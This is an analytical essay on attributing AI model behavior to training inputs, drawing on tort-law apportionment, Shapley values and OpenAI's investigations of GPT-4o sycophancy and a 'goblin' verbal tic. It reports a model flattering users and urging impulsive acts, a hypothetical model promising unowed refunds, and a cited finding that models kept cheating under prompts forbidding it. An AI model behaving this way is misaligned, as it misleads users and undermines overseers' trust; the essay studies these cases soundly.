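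Methods based on one run also have difficulty with a principle that affects every example in a stage. Zhang and colleagues found that their scores could reveal deliberately corrupted images concentrated in a few batches, but were less able to do so when the images were spread across all batches. There was little to compare without batches free of the corruption. The same problem arises when a principle guides every answer in a dataset, because it influences every batch.

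Datamodels don't have this problem, since they need only a list of which inputs were present and the result of each run. A developer could use one for principles, filters and reward models without changing the mathematics, although Heidari and colleagues tested only groups of data. With just one principle, one filter and one reward model, a datamodel may not be necessary. These inputs have eight combinations, and running each with five seeds would take 40 post-training runs from the same pretrained model. A developer could afford that for a pipeline as small as the one Khursheed and colleagues used, but would first have to decide what the filter and the reward model check when the principle is absent.

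None of these studies includes such an experiment, at small scale or on a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues describe applying their method to large models as an open question, and the tensor network results only cover models up to 7 billion parameters. The interactions in small models may also differ from those in large ones. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, for example, the answer style that became dominant depended on model size. A company could use small models to find the interactions that seem to matter, but it would still need to repeat at least the four-cell comparisons for those interactions at the size it plans to release.

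## Does responsibility follow causal share?

Courts often have to divide one loss among several people whose acts were all necessary for it. They can't refuse to do so just because the causes interact, since someone has to compensate the victim. Tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, therefore has ways to divide responsibility even when nobody can say how much of the harm each person caused.

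A person's causal contribution depends on what would have happened without their act. Their responsibility also depends on what they had a duty to do, how far they fell short of it, what they could foresee and what they could control. American judges commonly ask juries to express responsibility as percentages, but Edelman observes in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* that the theory behind this practice is little understood.

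### The but-for test

Under the usual legal test of causation, a wrongful act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This is a removal effect with a particular baseline. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) quotes the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian at 57 miles per hour where the limit is 50. The driver is liable for speeding only if driving at 50 would have avoided the collision or made the injury less severe. Because the baseline is careful driving rather than not driving at all, even the causal question depends on a judgment about duty.

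Jointly necessary acts all pass this test, but when a harm is overdetermined, there may be no act that passes. If two careless campers each start a fire large enough to burn down a lodge, and the fires merge, each camper can truthfully say that the lodge would have burned anyway. Ferey and Dehez explain in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016) that letting both go free offends common sense, and that US guidance now treats each fire as a cause.

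A harder case is three people who push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually occurred. Each push was necessary to a pair that could have moved the car, so all three people caused the fall. But the test gives only a yes or no for each person, so a court still has to decide how much each should pay.

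### Dividing by causation, then by responsibility

The American Law Institute publishes Restatements, which summarize US law and recommend rules to courts. It wrote the apportionment volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts after nearly every US jurisdiction had adopted comparative liability, under which courts compare the parties' responsibility.

The volume recommends that the judge or jury first divide the harm by causation into the smallest parts the evidence allows. For each part, they would then assign percentages of responsibility, adding up to 100%, to the people who caused it.

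In one of the Restatement's examples, a careless driver hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the passenger door open, and the passenger is thrown out. The jury first estimates what injuries the passenger would have suffered if the door had stayed closed. The driver alone pays for those, because the latch did not cause them. The driver and the manufacturer share the cost of the additional injuries, which required both the crash and the defect. If the jury skipped the first step, it could make the manufacturer pay for harm it did not cause, just because its fault was serious.

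### A loss as a cooperative game

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) expresses the two steps mathematically. The players are the wrongdoers, and v(S) is the damage that the wrongdoers in S would have caused without the others.

They concentrate on successive wrongdoers, each of whom makes the harm worse. Suppose the first causes damage d₁, and the second adds d₂, which could not have happened without the first. Then v(first) = d₁, v(second) = 0 and v(both) = d₁ + d₂. They call this a sequential liability game. The ordinary Shapley value makes the first wrongdoer pay d₁ and splits d₂ equally. A weighted Shapley value replaces the equal split with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1:

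first wrongdoer pays d₁ + w₁ × d₂

second wrongdoer pays w₂ × d₂

The damages d₁ and d₂ come from the first step of the Restatement's method, and the weights come from the second. If a third wrongdoer adds d₃, all three share d₃ according to their weights, but the third pays nothing toward d₁ or d₂.

Ferey and Dehez find the same arithmetic in a 2001 English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs. Webb, whose leg was vulnerable because of childhood polio, tripped on a badly maintained forecourt at the bank where she worked. Her hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall alone at £53,945 and from the amputation at £112,008. The amputation required both the fall and the bad advice, so the causal shares of that part are equal. But the court thought the hospital trust "much more responsible" for it and assigned 75% of that part to the trust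 and 25% to the bank.

| | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the fall | £53,945 | £0 |
| Amputation, split equally | £56,004 | £56,004 |
| Total with an equal split | £109,949 | £56,004 |
| Amputation, weighted for fault | £28,002 | £84,006 |
| Total weighted for fault | £81,947 | £84,006 |

Weighting for fault moves about £28,000 from the bank to the trust without any change in the causal facts.

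Those facts do limit what the court can decide. Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if no group of wrongdoers pays less than the damage it would have caused alone, or more than the damage its acts added. The bank therefore had to pay at least £53,945, and the trust could not pay more than £112,008. Every division within those limits corresponds to some set of weights. When acts are jointly necessary for the whole loss, the limits no longer restrict the division, and one wrongdoer could pay any share of the loss, including none or all of it.

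This makes the formula a weaker justification than it may appear. A split of 60% and 40% for the amputation would also have been a weighted Shapley value. The court chose 25% and 75% by comparing a neglected forecourt with bad medical advice, without using the formula.

In the case of the two fires, the limits contradict each other. Each camper would have to pay at least the whole loss, because either fire alone would have caused it, and at most nothing, because neither added to it. The ordinary Shapley value still gives each camper half. The Principles of European Tort Law also presume equal shares when several activities probably contributed to a harm but none caused the whole or any identifiable part of it.

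Courts have lists of factors for setting the weights. One from British Columbia, which Alexi's *The factors of a good cause of action* reproduces, includes the duty each party owed, the number and timing of their negligent acts, and the gravity of the risk. It suggests that someone who breaks safety rules on purpose may deserve more blame than someone who responds badly in an emergency, and that whoever was negligent first will usually be more at fault. In Mrs. Webb's case, however, the English court put three quarters of the responsibility for the amputation on the party that acted second.

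People can apply such considerations very differently. Votruba (2020) asked participants to read about a car accident and divide the responsibility for it, and the shares they gave the defendant varied widely.

### Shares that make people careful

Many economists who study tort law care less about dividing past losses fairly than about preventing future ones. Van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009), in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, argue that each person should pay for the increase in expected harm that their carelessness caused, given what the others did. If the risks are additive, these payments add up to the loss, apart from any part due to background causes. If the risks reinforce each other, the payments exceed it.

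Van Velthoven and van Wijck apply their rule to *Rouse v Squires*, an English case in which a careless driver's truck skidded and blocked two lanes of a motorway. Several minutes later, a second careless driver failed to stop and killed a man who was helping at the scene. The court attributed 25% of the blame to the first driver and 75% to the second. Under the rule, each driver should pay 100% of the loss, because care by either would have prevented the death. The victim's family would receive the amount of the loss, and the state would keep the rest.

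Suppose the expected loss is 100 when both drivers are careless and zero otherwise, and that taking care would cost either driver 80. If they split the loss 25% and 75%, neither gains by taking care when the other is careless, so they may cause a loss of 100 that one of them could have prevented for 80. If each had to pay the full 100, either would take care if the other were careless. Their payments would add up to 200% of the loss, which would be a defect in a division of credit but here gives both drivers the right incentive.

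Lando and Schweizer show that removal effects can also be too small. In their example, two firms can each pollute a river. One polluter kills 70 fish and two kill 100, each fish is worth 1, and preventing the pollution costs each firm 49. If both pollute, each firm's removal effect is 30. A firm that expects the other to pollute would rather pay 30 than 49, so both may pollute, destroying fish worth 100 to save 98 in prevention costs. Under the Shapley value, each firm would pay 50 if both polluted, the average of 70 and 30, so both prefer to prevent the pollution.

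Lando and Schweizer prove more generally that the Shapley value gives efficient incentives when wrongdoers act simultaneously, even though the payments add up to the loss. This is compatible with the 200% rule for the two drivers because they assume that courts know the best standard of care and that anyone who meets it pays nothing. If the cheapest solution is for one particular driver to be careful, only that driver can be negligent, and he pays the full 100 if he isn't careful. Van Velthoven and van Wijck's rule doesn't require the court to know what care costs.

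Their rule requires the wrongdoers to act independently. If they coordinate, a combined bill of 200 for a loss of 100 could lead them to spend too much on prevention. In that case, Van Velthoven and van Wijck prefer joint liability, which makes the group pay exactly the loss. The best payment rule for preventing harm therefore depends on how the causes interact, how people make decisions, and what courts know.

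### Equal causes, unequal responsibility

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, argue that one person can contribute more than another to a single event. They measure each person's share by counting the sets of actual acts that were sufficient for the event only with that person's act included, then dividing by the sum of everyone's counts.

In Braham and van Hees's example, a committee of five adopts a proposal if the first member votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favor. The first member's vote is necessary to 11 sufficient sets of votes and each other vote to 3, so the first member's share is 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each. This measure is closely related to the Banzhaf value, scaled so that the shares add up to 1. Braham and van Hees avoid the Shapley value because they see no reason to accept its additivity condition for a single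 event. Whether causation comes in degrees at all is still an open question, which Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) discuss in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*.

But even Braham and van Hees don't treat a causal share as a share of responsibility. They describe a junior officer who orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer stands by silently. The soldiers would have obeyed the senior officer if he had objected. The order and the silence were both necessary, so each officer's causal share is one half. But the senior officer is more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution.

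Someone can also deserve blame without having contributed. Suppose a harmful proposal needs 51 votes, and three members with 35, 20 and 15 votes support it. The first two can pass it together, and neither could pass it with only the third member's help. Yet the third member voted for a foreseeable harm, and that vote was irrelevant only because of how the others voted.

Braham and van Hees add that shares of responsibility, unlike their causal shares, need not sum to 1. Two people can each be fully to blame for the same death, although their shares of the compensation must add up to the fixed sum owed.

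### Three teams and one release

Suppose a company's customer-service model promises refunds that the company doesn't owe, and honoring them costs $900,000. One team wrote a vague principle about resolving complaints. A second built a filter that failed to remove training examples with invented refunds. A third approved the release. A clearer principle, a working filter and a decision to delay would each have prevented the entire loss.

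A team's causal share depends on which outcome is being explained. The release team has no causal share in how often the model promises false refunds, because approving a finished model doesn't change its answers. But it is as necessary as the other teams to the loss of money. An analysis of training inputs alone would therefore leave out a team that may bear much of the responsibility.

The Restatement's first step cannot divide the financial loss, because no part of it would have happened without all three failures. The second step depends on what each team did and knew. If the principle team ignored a reviewer's comment about the wording, the filter team skipped a required check, and the release team saw false refunds in the test results but went ahead, the company might set the weights at 1, 2 and 3. If instead the filter team ran the check, found the problem and hid it, the release team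 saw a clean report and was at fault only for not asking more questions, so the weights might be 1, 4 and 1.

| | Principle team | Filter team | Release team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided if this team had acted properly | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Equal split | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Release team saw the warning | $150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Filter team hid the warning | $150,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 |

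The principle, the training data, the model and the loss are the same in both versions, so no retraining experiment could distinguish them. The company would have to look at emails, test reports and job descriptions.

Causal evidence still matters for deciding who belongs in the table. If retraining showed that a working filter would have made no difference, the filter team should not pay for this loss. The company could still discipline the team for skipping the check or hiding the result, much as one might blame the third voter.

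In the first version, the company can defend giving the release team a larger share because that team knew about the problem and had the authority to stop the release. A ratio of exactly 3 to 2 would be harder to defend against one of 2 to 1, and Votruba's results suggest that reasonable people would choose quite different numbers. The company can reduce this disagreement by deciding in advance which checks each team must perform, who can stop a release, and how seriously to treat a concealed warning. The division then depends on those rules and on evidence of who broke them, and doesn't require a unique causal share for each team.

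## Is "which human input caused this behavior?" a well-posed question?

A question is well posed if people who agree on all the relevant facts must give the same answer. OpenAI has published two investigations into unwanted behavior in its models, one about flattery and one about goblins. Both are good test cases for "which human input caused this behavior?" because they describe what the company changed and what it thinks went wrong.

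### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

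The evidence doesn't establish that the three changes interacted, though this sounds like an interaction. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so a change that looked beneficial could still have made the model slightly more sycophantic. The fault could have come from three small increases that added up, or from three changes that were harmless unless combined. To tell these apart, OpenAI would need sycophancy rates for all eight combinations of the three changes, and it reports none for the single changes or the pairs. It rolled back the whole update at once, which suggests that the update caused the fault but doesn't show which changes were responsible.

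The weakened reward signal makes it even harder to name one cause. Suppose the old signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the new signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If developers give each signal half the weight, the candid answer's lead falls from 2 points to 0.5. Diluting the old signal accounts for 1 point of this drop, and the new signal's higher score for flattery accounts for the other 0.5. A new signal that scored both answers equally would still have halved the lead. We could describe the same decision to split the weight by saying that the new signal caused the sycophancy or that the old one stopped preventing it.

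### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Selecting it added a system prompt that told the model to be nerdy, playful and wise.

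A word count alone can't identify a verbal tic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) points out that some subjects call for repetition, so the fair comparison is with writing that has a similar purpose and audience. OpenAI found that the model's mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. This is strong evidence that the habit was concentrated in Nerdy responses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. The Nerdy prompt itself encourages whimsical language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than others do.

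OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the creature answers in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure doesn't measure how strong the preference was. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which could explain their higher scores. A developer could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again.

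The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt. That inference is reasonable, but some other reward or dataset could have raised both rates. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

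OpenAI also suspects a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, and developers reuse the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The next model learns the habit from those examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", so such a loop was possible. To measure the loop's effect, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without those examples.

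Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but they rose again in GPT-5.5, which launched without it. The habit could therefore persist without the Nerdy prompt. This doesn't rule out the Nerdy reward as a cause, because GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the problem.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* called the Nerdy training "the culprit" and said that Nerdy "drove" 66.7% of goblin mentions. But that figure is the share of mentions that appeared in Nerdy responses. The share that the Nerdy reward caused could be larger, since the reward may also have produced goblin mentions in other responses, or smaller, since the prompt may have produced some without the reward.

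### One cause, one alternative, one human

"Which human input caused this behavior?" presupposes that the behavior has one cause. *Causal selection in context* (2025) explains that on a leading philosophical account of causation, developed by James Woodward, no effect has a single cause. A dropped cigarette starts a forest fire only if there is oxygen in the air. People mention the cigarette and leave out the oxygen, and philosophers call this choice causal selection. The goblins required a pretrained model that had learned the word, probably a reward that favored it, and some way for the habit to spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

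The question also leaves out what to compare the behavior with, and we have seen that the choice of baseline can change each input's share. A contrastive question fixes this by asking why one thing happened rather than another. The answer has to cite something that differed between the two cases. There are several such questions about the goblins:

| Contrast | What differed |
|---|---|
| Nerdy responses rather than other responses from the same model | The system prompt and the users, but not the training |
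| Late in a training run rather than early | The updates in between, including those from the Nerdy reward |
| GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.4 without Nerdy | Possibly the reused examples, but OpenAI gives no full list of changes |
| Goblins rather than dragons | Unknown |

The Nerdy reward can't be the answer to the first question, because the same trained model produced both kinds of response. Neither side of the comparison in the third question used the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt can't be the answer there. Someone who says that "Nerdy" caused the goblins could be right about the second question while a listener thinks they are answering the third.

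It's also unclear what counts as a human input. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a goblin dataset to study how habits spread. They wrote a system prompt instructing a small model, Qwen3-4B, to always include "Goblin" in its answers, and a keyword filter discarded any answer without the word. If a human input is text that a person wrote, the instruction counts but the thousands of answers don't. If it is anything a person chose, everything counts, including the decision to use Qwen3-4B. People chose the filter's simple rule, but it acted on text they hadn't written and mostly didn't need to read.

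The sycophancy case has the same problem. The thumbs-up ratings came from people, but those people didn't decide to train on the ratings or how much weight to give them. "Human input" might also mean the decision to release the update. Even a single dataset can mix human and model input, since OpenAI says its fine-tuning examples are "written by humans or existing models".

Each of the narrower questions below specifies a comparison, so it has an answer even when nobody has made the comparison yet.

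### What differed from the previous model?

A developer can answer this by listing every change between two releases, then restoring the old version of each, alone and in combination. This method excludes inputs that stayed the same, even necessary ones. The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters calls a cause an actual difference maker if it varied among the cases being compared, and a potential one if it didn't vary but would have made a difference if it had. In most comparisons between consecutive models, the transformer architecture is only a potential difference maker.

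For GPT-4o, the actual difference makers include the reward signal from user ratings, the memory changes and the fresher data. OpenAI says that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

The Nerdy prompt can't explain the rise in goblin mentions in GPT-5.5. It was available in GPT-5.4 until March and never in GPT-5.5, so its absence should have reduced them, and something else must have increased them by more. The reused examples are a plausible cause, but OpenAI doesn't say how many creature examples GPT-5.4's fine-tuning data contained, or whether GPT-5.5's training used the Nerdy reward. Comparing the two models on both points would narrow the answer considerably without any retraining.

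### Which single change would remove the behavior?

The comparison here is between the full pipeline and the same pipeline with one change, including all of that change's downstream effects. For example, removing the Nerdy reward would also change the answers available for reuse.

Retiring the Nerdy personality was one such change, at least for users of an existing model. If Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins at the same rate as other responses, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppressed the words but didn't remove the tendency, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

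OpenAI removed the training reward that favored goblins and filtered out training examples with creature words, but it gives no separate results for the two fixes. Those results would show whether either fix is enough alone, or whether the habit is overdetermined, with the reward and the reused examples each able to sustain it.

Adding something to training can also reduce an unwanted behavior. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on goblin answers with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The habit spread to an average of 39.4% of responses under other prompts. When they added a penalty for changing how the model answers without any system prompt, that average fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. The missing penalty therefore looks like a cause of the spread, although nobody would list it among the training inputs.

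For one particular response, the relevant quantity is the probability of necessity, which Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, define as follows:

probability of necessity = probability that the behavior would not have occurred without the input, given that both occurred

If Nerdy users and other users send similar messages, and each response mentions goblins at most once, the rate of goblin mentions without the Nerdy prompt is about 1/78 of the rate with it. So at least 98.7% of the goblin mentions in Nerdy responses would not have appeared without the prompt.

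That number is easy to misuse because it concerns the prompt, not the reward. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the same probability for the reward, since that requires a model trained without the reward. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) points out that an average effect shows whether a chemical is harmful in general, but not how likely it is to have caused a specific person's cancer. Likewise, even if the Nerdy reward raised goblin rates everywhere, a particular goblin in an ordinary response might have appeared without it.

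### Which input fixes the content and which the strength?

Two causes can be equally necessary for a result and still affect different things about it. *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non parity* compares DNA with RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. A biologist could get a cell to make any protein chain of a given length by changing the DNA sequence. Changing the enzyme affects whether the cell makes the protein and how fast, but the biologist can't use it to choose which protein the cell makes.

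Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls this property specificity. In the sense relevant here, a cause is specific if it can take many values and different values produce correspondingly different effects. A radio's tuning dial is a specific cause of what we hear, but its power switch isn't. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, discusses the related contrast in biology between causes that instruct development and causes that only permit it.

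To find the input that determines the content of a behavior, a developer needs to try several versions of each input, not just include or remove it. In the dataset of Zhao and colleagues, the obvious candidate is the instruction to include "Goblin". If the instruction and the filter had used "Dragon" instead, the same procedure would presumably have produced a model that talks about dragons. Changing the number of examples would mostly affect how often the model uses whichever word is in the instruction.

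OpenAI's case is less clear, because nobody there is reported to have asked for goblins. The part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI published asks for playful language and mentions no creatures. One possibility is that the reward scored goblins above other playful images, and so helped fix the content. Another is that it scored all creature metaphors about equally, and the model already preferred goblins. Ideal reward training leaves the proportions among equally rewarded answers unchanged, so in the second case the reward would have fixed the strength of the behavior and the earlier model its content.

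OpenAI's audit can't distinguish between these, because it compared answers containing creature words with answers containing none. A useful test would swap "goblin" for "dragon", "wizard" and "hamster" in the same answers, compare the rewards, and compare how often the model used each word before the Nerdy training. Raccoons and pigeons were also among the tics, which suggests that the reward favored a fairly broad range of words, but this is weak evidence because they may have spread in some other way.

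The answer also depends on the range of alternatives. *Measuring causal specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues) shows that a cause's specificity isn't well defined without a probability for each of its possible states. If OpenAI was choosing only between the Nerdy reward and no reward, the reward worked more like a switch. If it was choosing among rewards for many personalities, each of which would have left its own verbal tic, the choice was more like the tuning dial.

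### Which inputs are enough on a given base model?

A developer can answer this by starting from the base model and adding only the inputs in question. The matching quantity for single cases is Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency:

probability of sufficiency = probability that the input would produce the behavior, given that neither occurred

No answer has been published for the goblins in GPT-5.1 and its successors. OpenAI doesn't report how often goblins appear when the Nerdy reward is the only change to training. Even the sufficiency of the Nerdy prompt is unknown, because it depends on the actual rates and OpenAI gives only their ratio. If goblins appeared in 39% of Nerdy responses and 0.5% of others, adding the prompt to an ordinary response would often produce one. If the rates were 0.78% and 0.01%, it almost never would. The probability of necessity is about 99% in both cases.

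Zhao and colleagues come closer to an answer, although for much smaller models. One of their training prompts was the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. After training on goblin answers with this prompt, a model's rate of using the word "goblin" was about 62 percentage points higher with it than with other prompts. So a Nerdy-like prompt and a set of goblin examples were enough to teach the habit, but not to spread it widely.

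In a further experiment, they trained in two stages, first on goblin answers with no system prompt and then on goblin answers with one of three other prompts. They measured the goblin rate when the second-stage prompt was absent.

| Training | Goblin rate outside the second stage's prompt |
|---|---|
| First stage only | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 68.0% |

The second stage added at most 0.4 points outside its own prompt when used alone, but 21.6 points when it followed the first stage. Zhao and colleagues think that training without a system prompt changes a default persona that influences the model's behavior under every prompt, and that this change makes the effects of later training spread more easily to other prompts.

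These rates allow us to calculate both probabilities, at least within limits. Take the first stage, with the second always present. The second stage alone produces goblins in 0.4% of responses, so of the 68.0% with both stages, at most 0.4 points would have occurred anyway. For the second stage, the overlap is much less certain. The 46.4% of responses that contain goblins after the first stage may all keep them after the second, or many may lose them while others gain them. Tian and Pearl prove how far each probability can range when all we have are rates like these:

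| | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, with the second present | 99–100% | 68% |
| Second stage, with the first present | 32–79% | 40–100% |

If further goblin training never removes a goblin from a response, the lower figures are correct. Either way, the two necessities add up to more than 100%, as the fractions for smoking and asbestos did.

The experiment suggests one explanation of OpenAI's case. Reused goblin examples may have entered fine-tuning data with ordinary prompts, as in the experiment's first stage, and made it easier for personality training to spread the habit. But Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate answers that all contained the word, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning in which only some answers did. Their results show that this combination can be enough to spread the habit, but they don't show that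 this happened at OpenAI.

### Who could have foreseen it?

No training run can show whether people should have foreseen the behavior. Answering that requires comparing what they knew when they made a decision with what they would have learned from a reasonable check, so the evidence is in test reports and messages. Foresight affects how much someone is at fault, which need not match how much their input contributed to the behavior.

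The sycophancy case has a fairly clear answer. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and before the release some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Those who approved the update could have known something was wrong, though the testers had not specifically reported sycophancy.

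Whether anyone could have foreseen the goblins depends on the date and on how general a prediction we expect. Before GPT-5.1, hardly anyone could have predicted the word "goblin". It was easier to predict that a habit learned under one prompt might appear under others. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models which had learned to cheat under one system prompt kept cheating under prompts that forbade it. After November 2025, OpenAI also knew about the 175% rise, but the numbers didn't look especially alarming at the time. If the habit was already concentrated in Nerdy responses, breaking the numbers down by personality might have led OpenAI to the reward before GPT-5.5 began training.

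The essay *the goblins are the paperclips*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI noticed the problem only because it appeared as a single noun that anyone could search for. A reward that made a model slightly overconfident would be much harder to spot, so an auditor should be cautious about treating a developer's failure to notice such a change as negligence.

### The case for a ranked list

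Engineers may find these distinctions excessive. They have a fault to fix and can't retrain the model for every combination, but they can use a list of causes ranked by likelihood to decide where to start. In the goblin investigation, for example, OpenAI compared its reward signals and removed one that stood out immediately. An auditor with a week to examine a pipeline would also be better off with a short list than with sixteen untested combinations.

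This approach also has a philosophical defense. *Causal selection in context* attributes to the philosopher Lauren Ross the view that choosing which cause to cite is partly pragmatic and partly objective. On this view, our interests set the goal, but once the goal is control, the facts determine which causes give us the most control, so a ranking for engineers isn't arbitrary.

*Causal selection in context* replies that the goal and the selected cause aren't independent, because scientists tend to set goals that suit the causes their methods can already detect. Developers face the same danger. An automated comparison of reward signals can find a suspicious reward, but it can't find a missing penalty or a property of the pretrained model. If the comparison is quick, rewards will tend to top the list of suspected causes.

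Ross's argument still supports ranking possible changes, even if it doesn't support dividing the behavior among causes. "Removing this reward would cut goblin mentions more than filtering these examples" is a testable claim about the current pipeline. The ranking becomes misleading when readers add up its entries or assume that the second change would have the same effect after the first. An engineer can prevent this by stating the baseline and each change's estimated effect, and by marking any two inputs that might replace each other. In the goblin case, these are the reward and the reused examples.

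### Do humans determine a model's values?

The share of training text that humans wrote is poor evidence of how much humans determine a model's values. In many pipelines, models now write most of the post-training data, but one sentence of instructions can control the content of thousands of synthetic answers, as the instruction to include "Goblin" did. People wrote nearly all of the older pretraining corpora without deciding anything about the values of future models.

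If "humans determine a model's values" means only that humans are somewhere in the causal history, it is true of every model, and also of the goblins, which come from human folklore. A stronger claim is that developers' present choices fix the content of the values. We can test this one value at a time, using specificity. A developer would write several versions of a principle, have the same model generate data from each, and see whether the trained models differ in the intended ways. The developer would then keep the principle fixed and change the model that generates the data. Askin and colleagues' experiments suggest that this second test matters, since they found that a teacher model can pass on misalignment even through text that another model wrote.

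The results could differ between values. For example, a model might follow its developers' written rule about bribery closely, whichever model generated the data, while its sense of humor came almost entirely from the generating model. Developers are most likely to lose control of what they leave unspecified. The published part of the Nerdy prompt asks for playfulness, so people chose that trait, but there is no evidence that anyone chose goblins as the way to express it.

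The humans in a training pipeline may also contribute values that aren't their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate a model's answers. They can extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, the ratings are meant to reflect the designers' values, and the designers are free to overrule the raters.

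A model that rates answers could fill the first role if designers check its ratings against their own and correct it. It could also provide some evidence about facts. It is harder to see how it could have the authority Coyne describes, which depends on raters being a random or representative sample of the population and on designers agreeing to be bound by their ratings. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore change little if the raters only extended the designers' judgment, but it would remove the public's say if the raters had authority.

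ChatGPT's users had none of these roles when they pressed the thumbs-up button. They were reacting to single answers, and OpenAI turned their reactions into a reward. The resulting sycophancy depended on a very large number of human judgments, but OpenAI's written principles discouraged it, and few of those users would have chosen it as a general policy.
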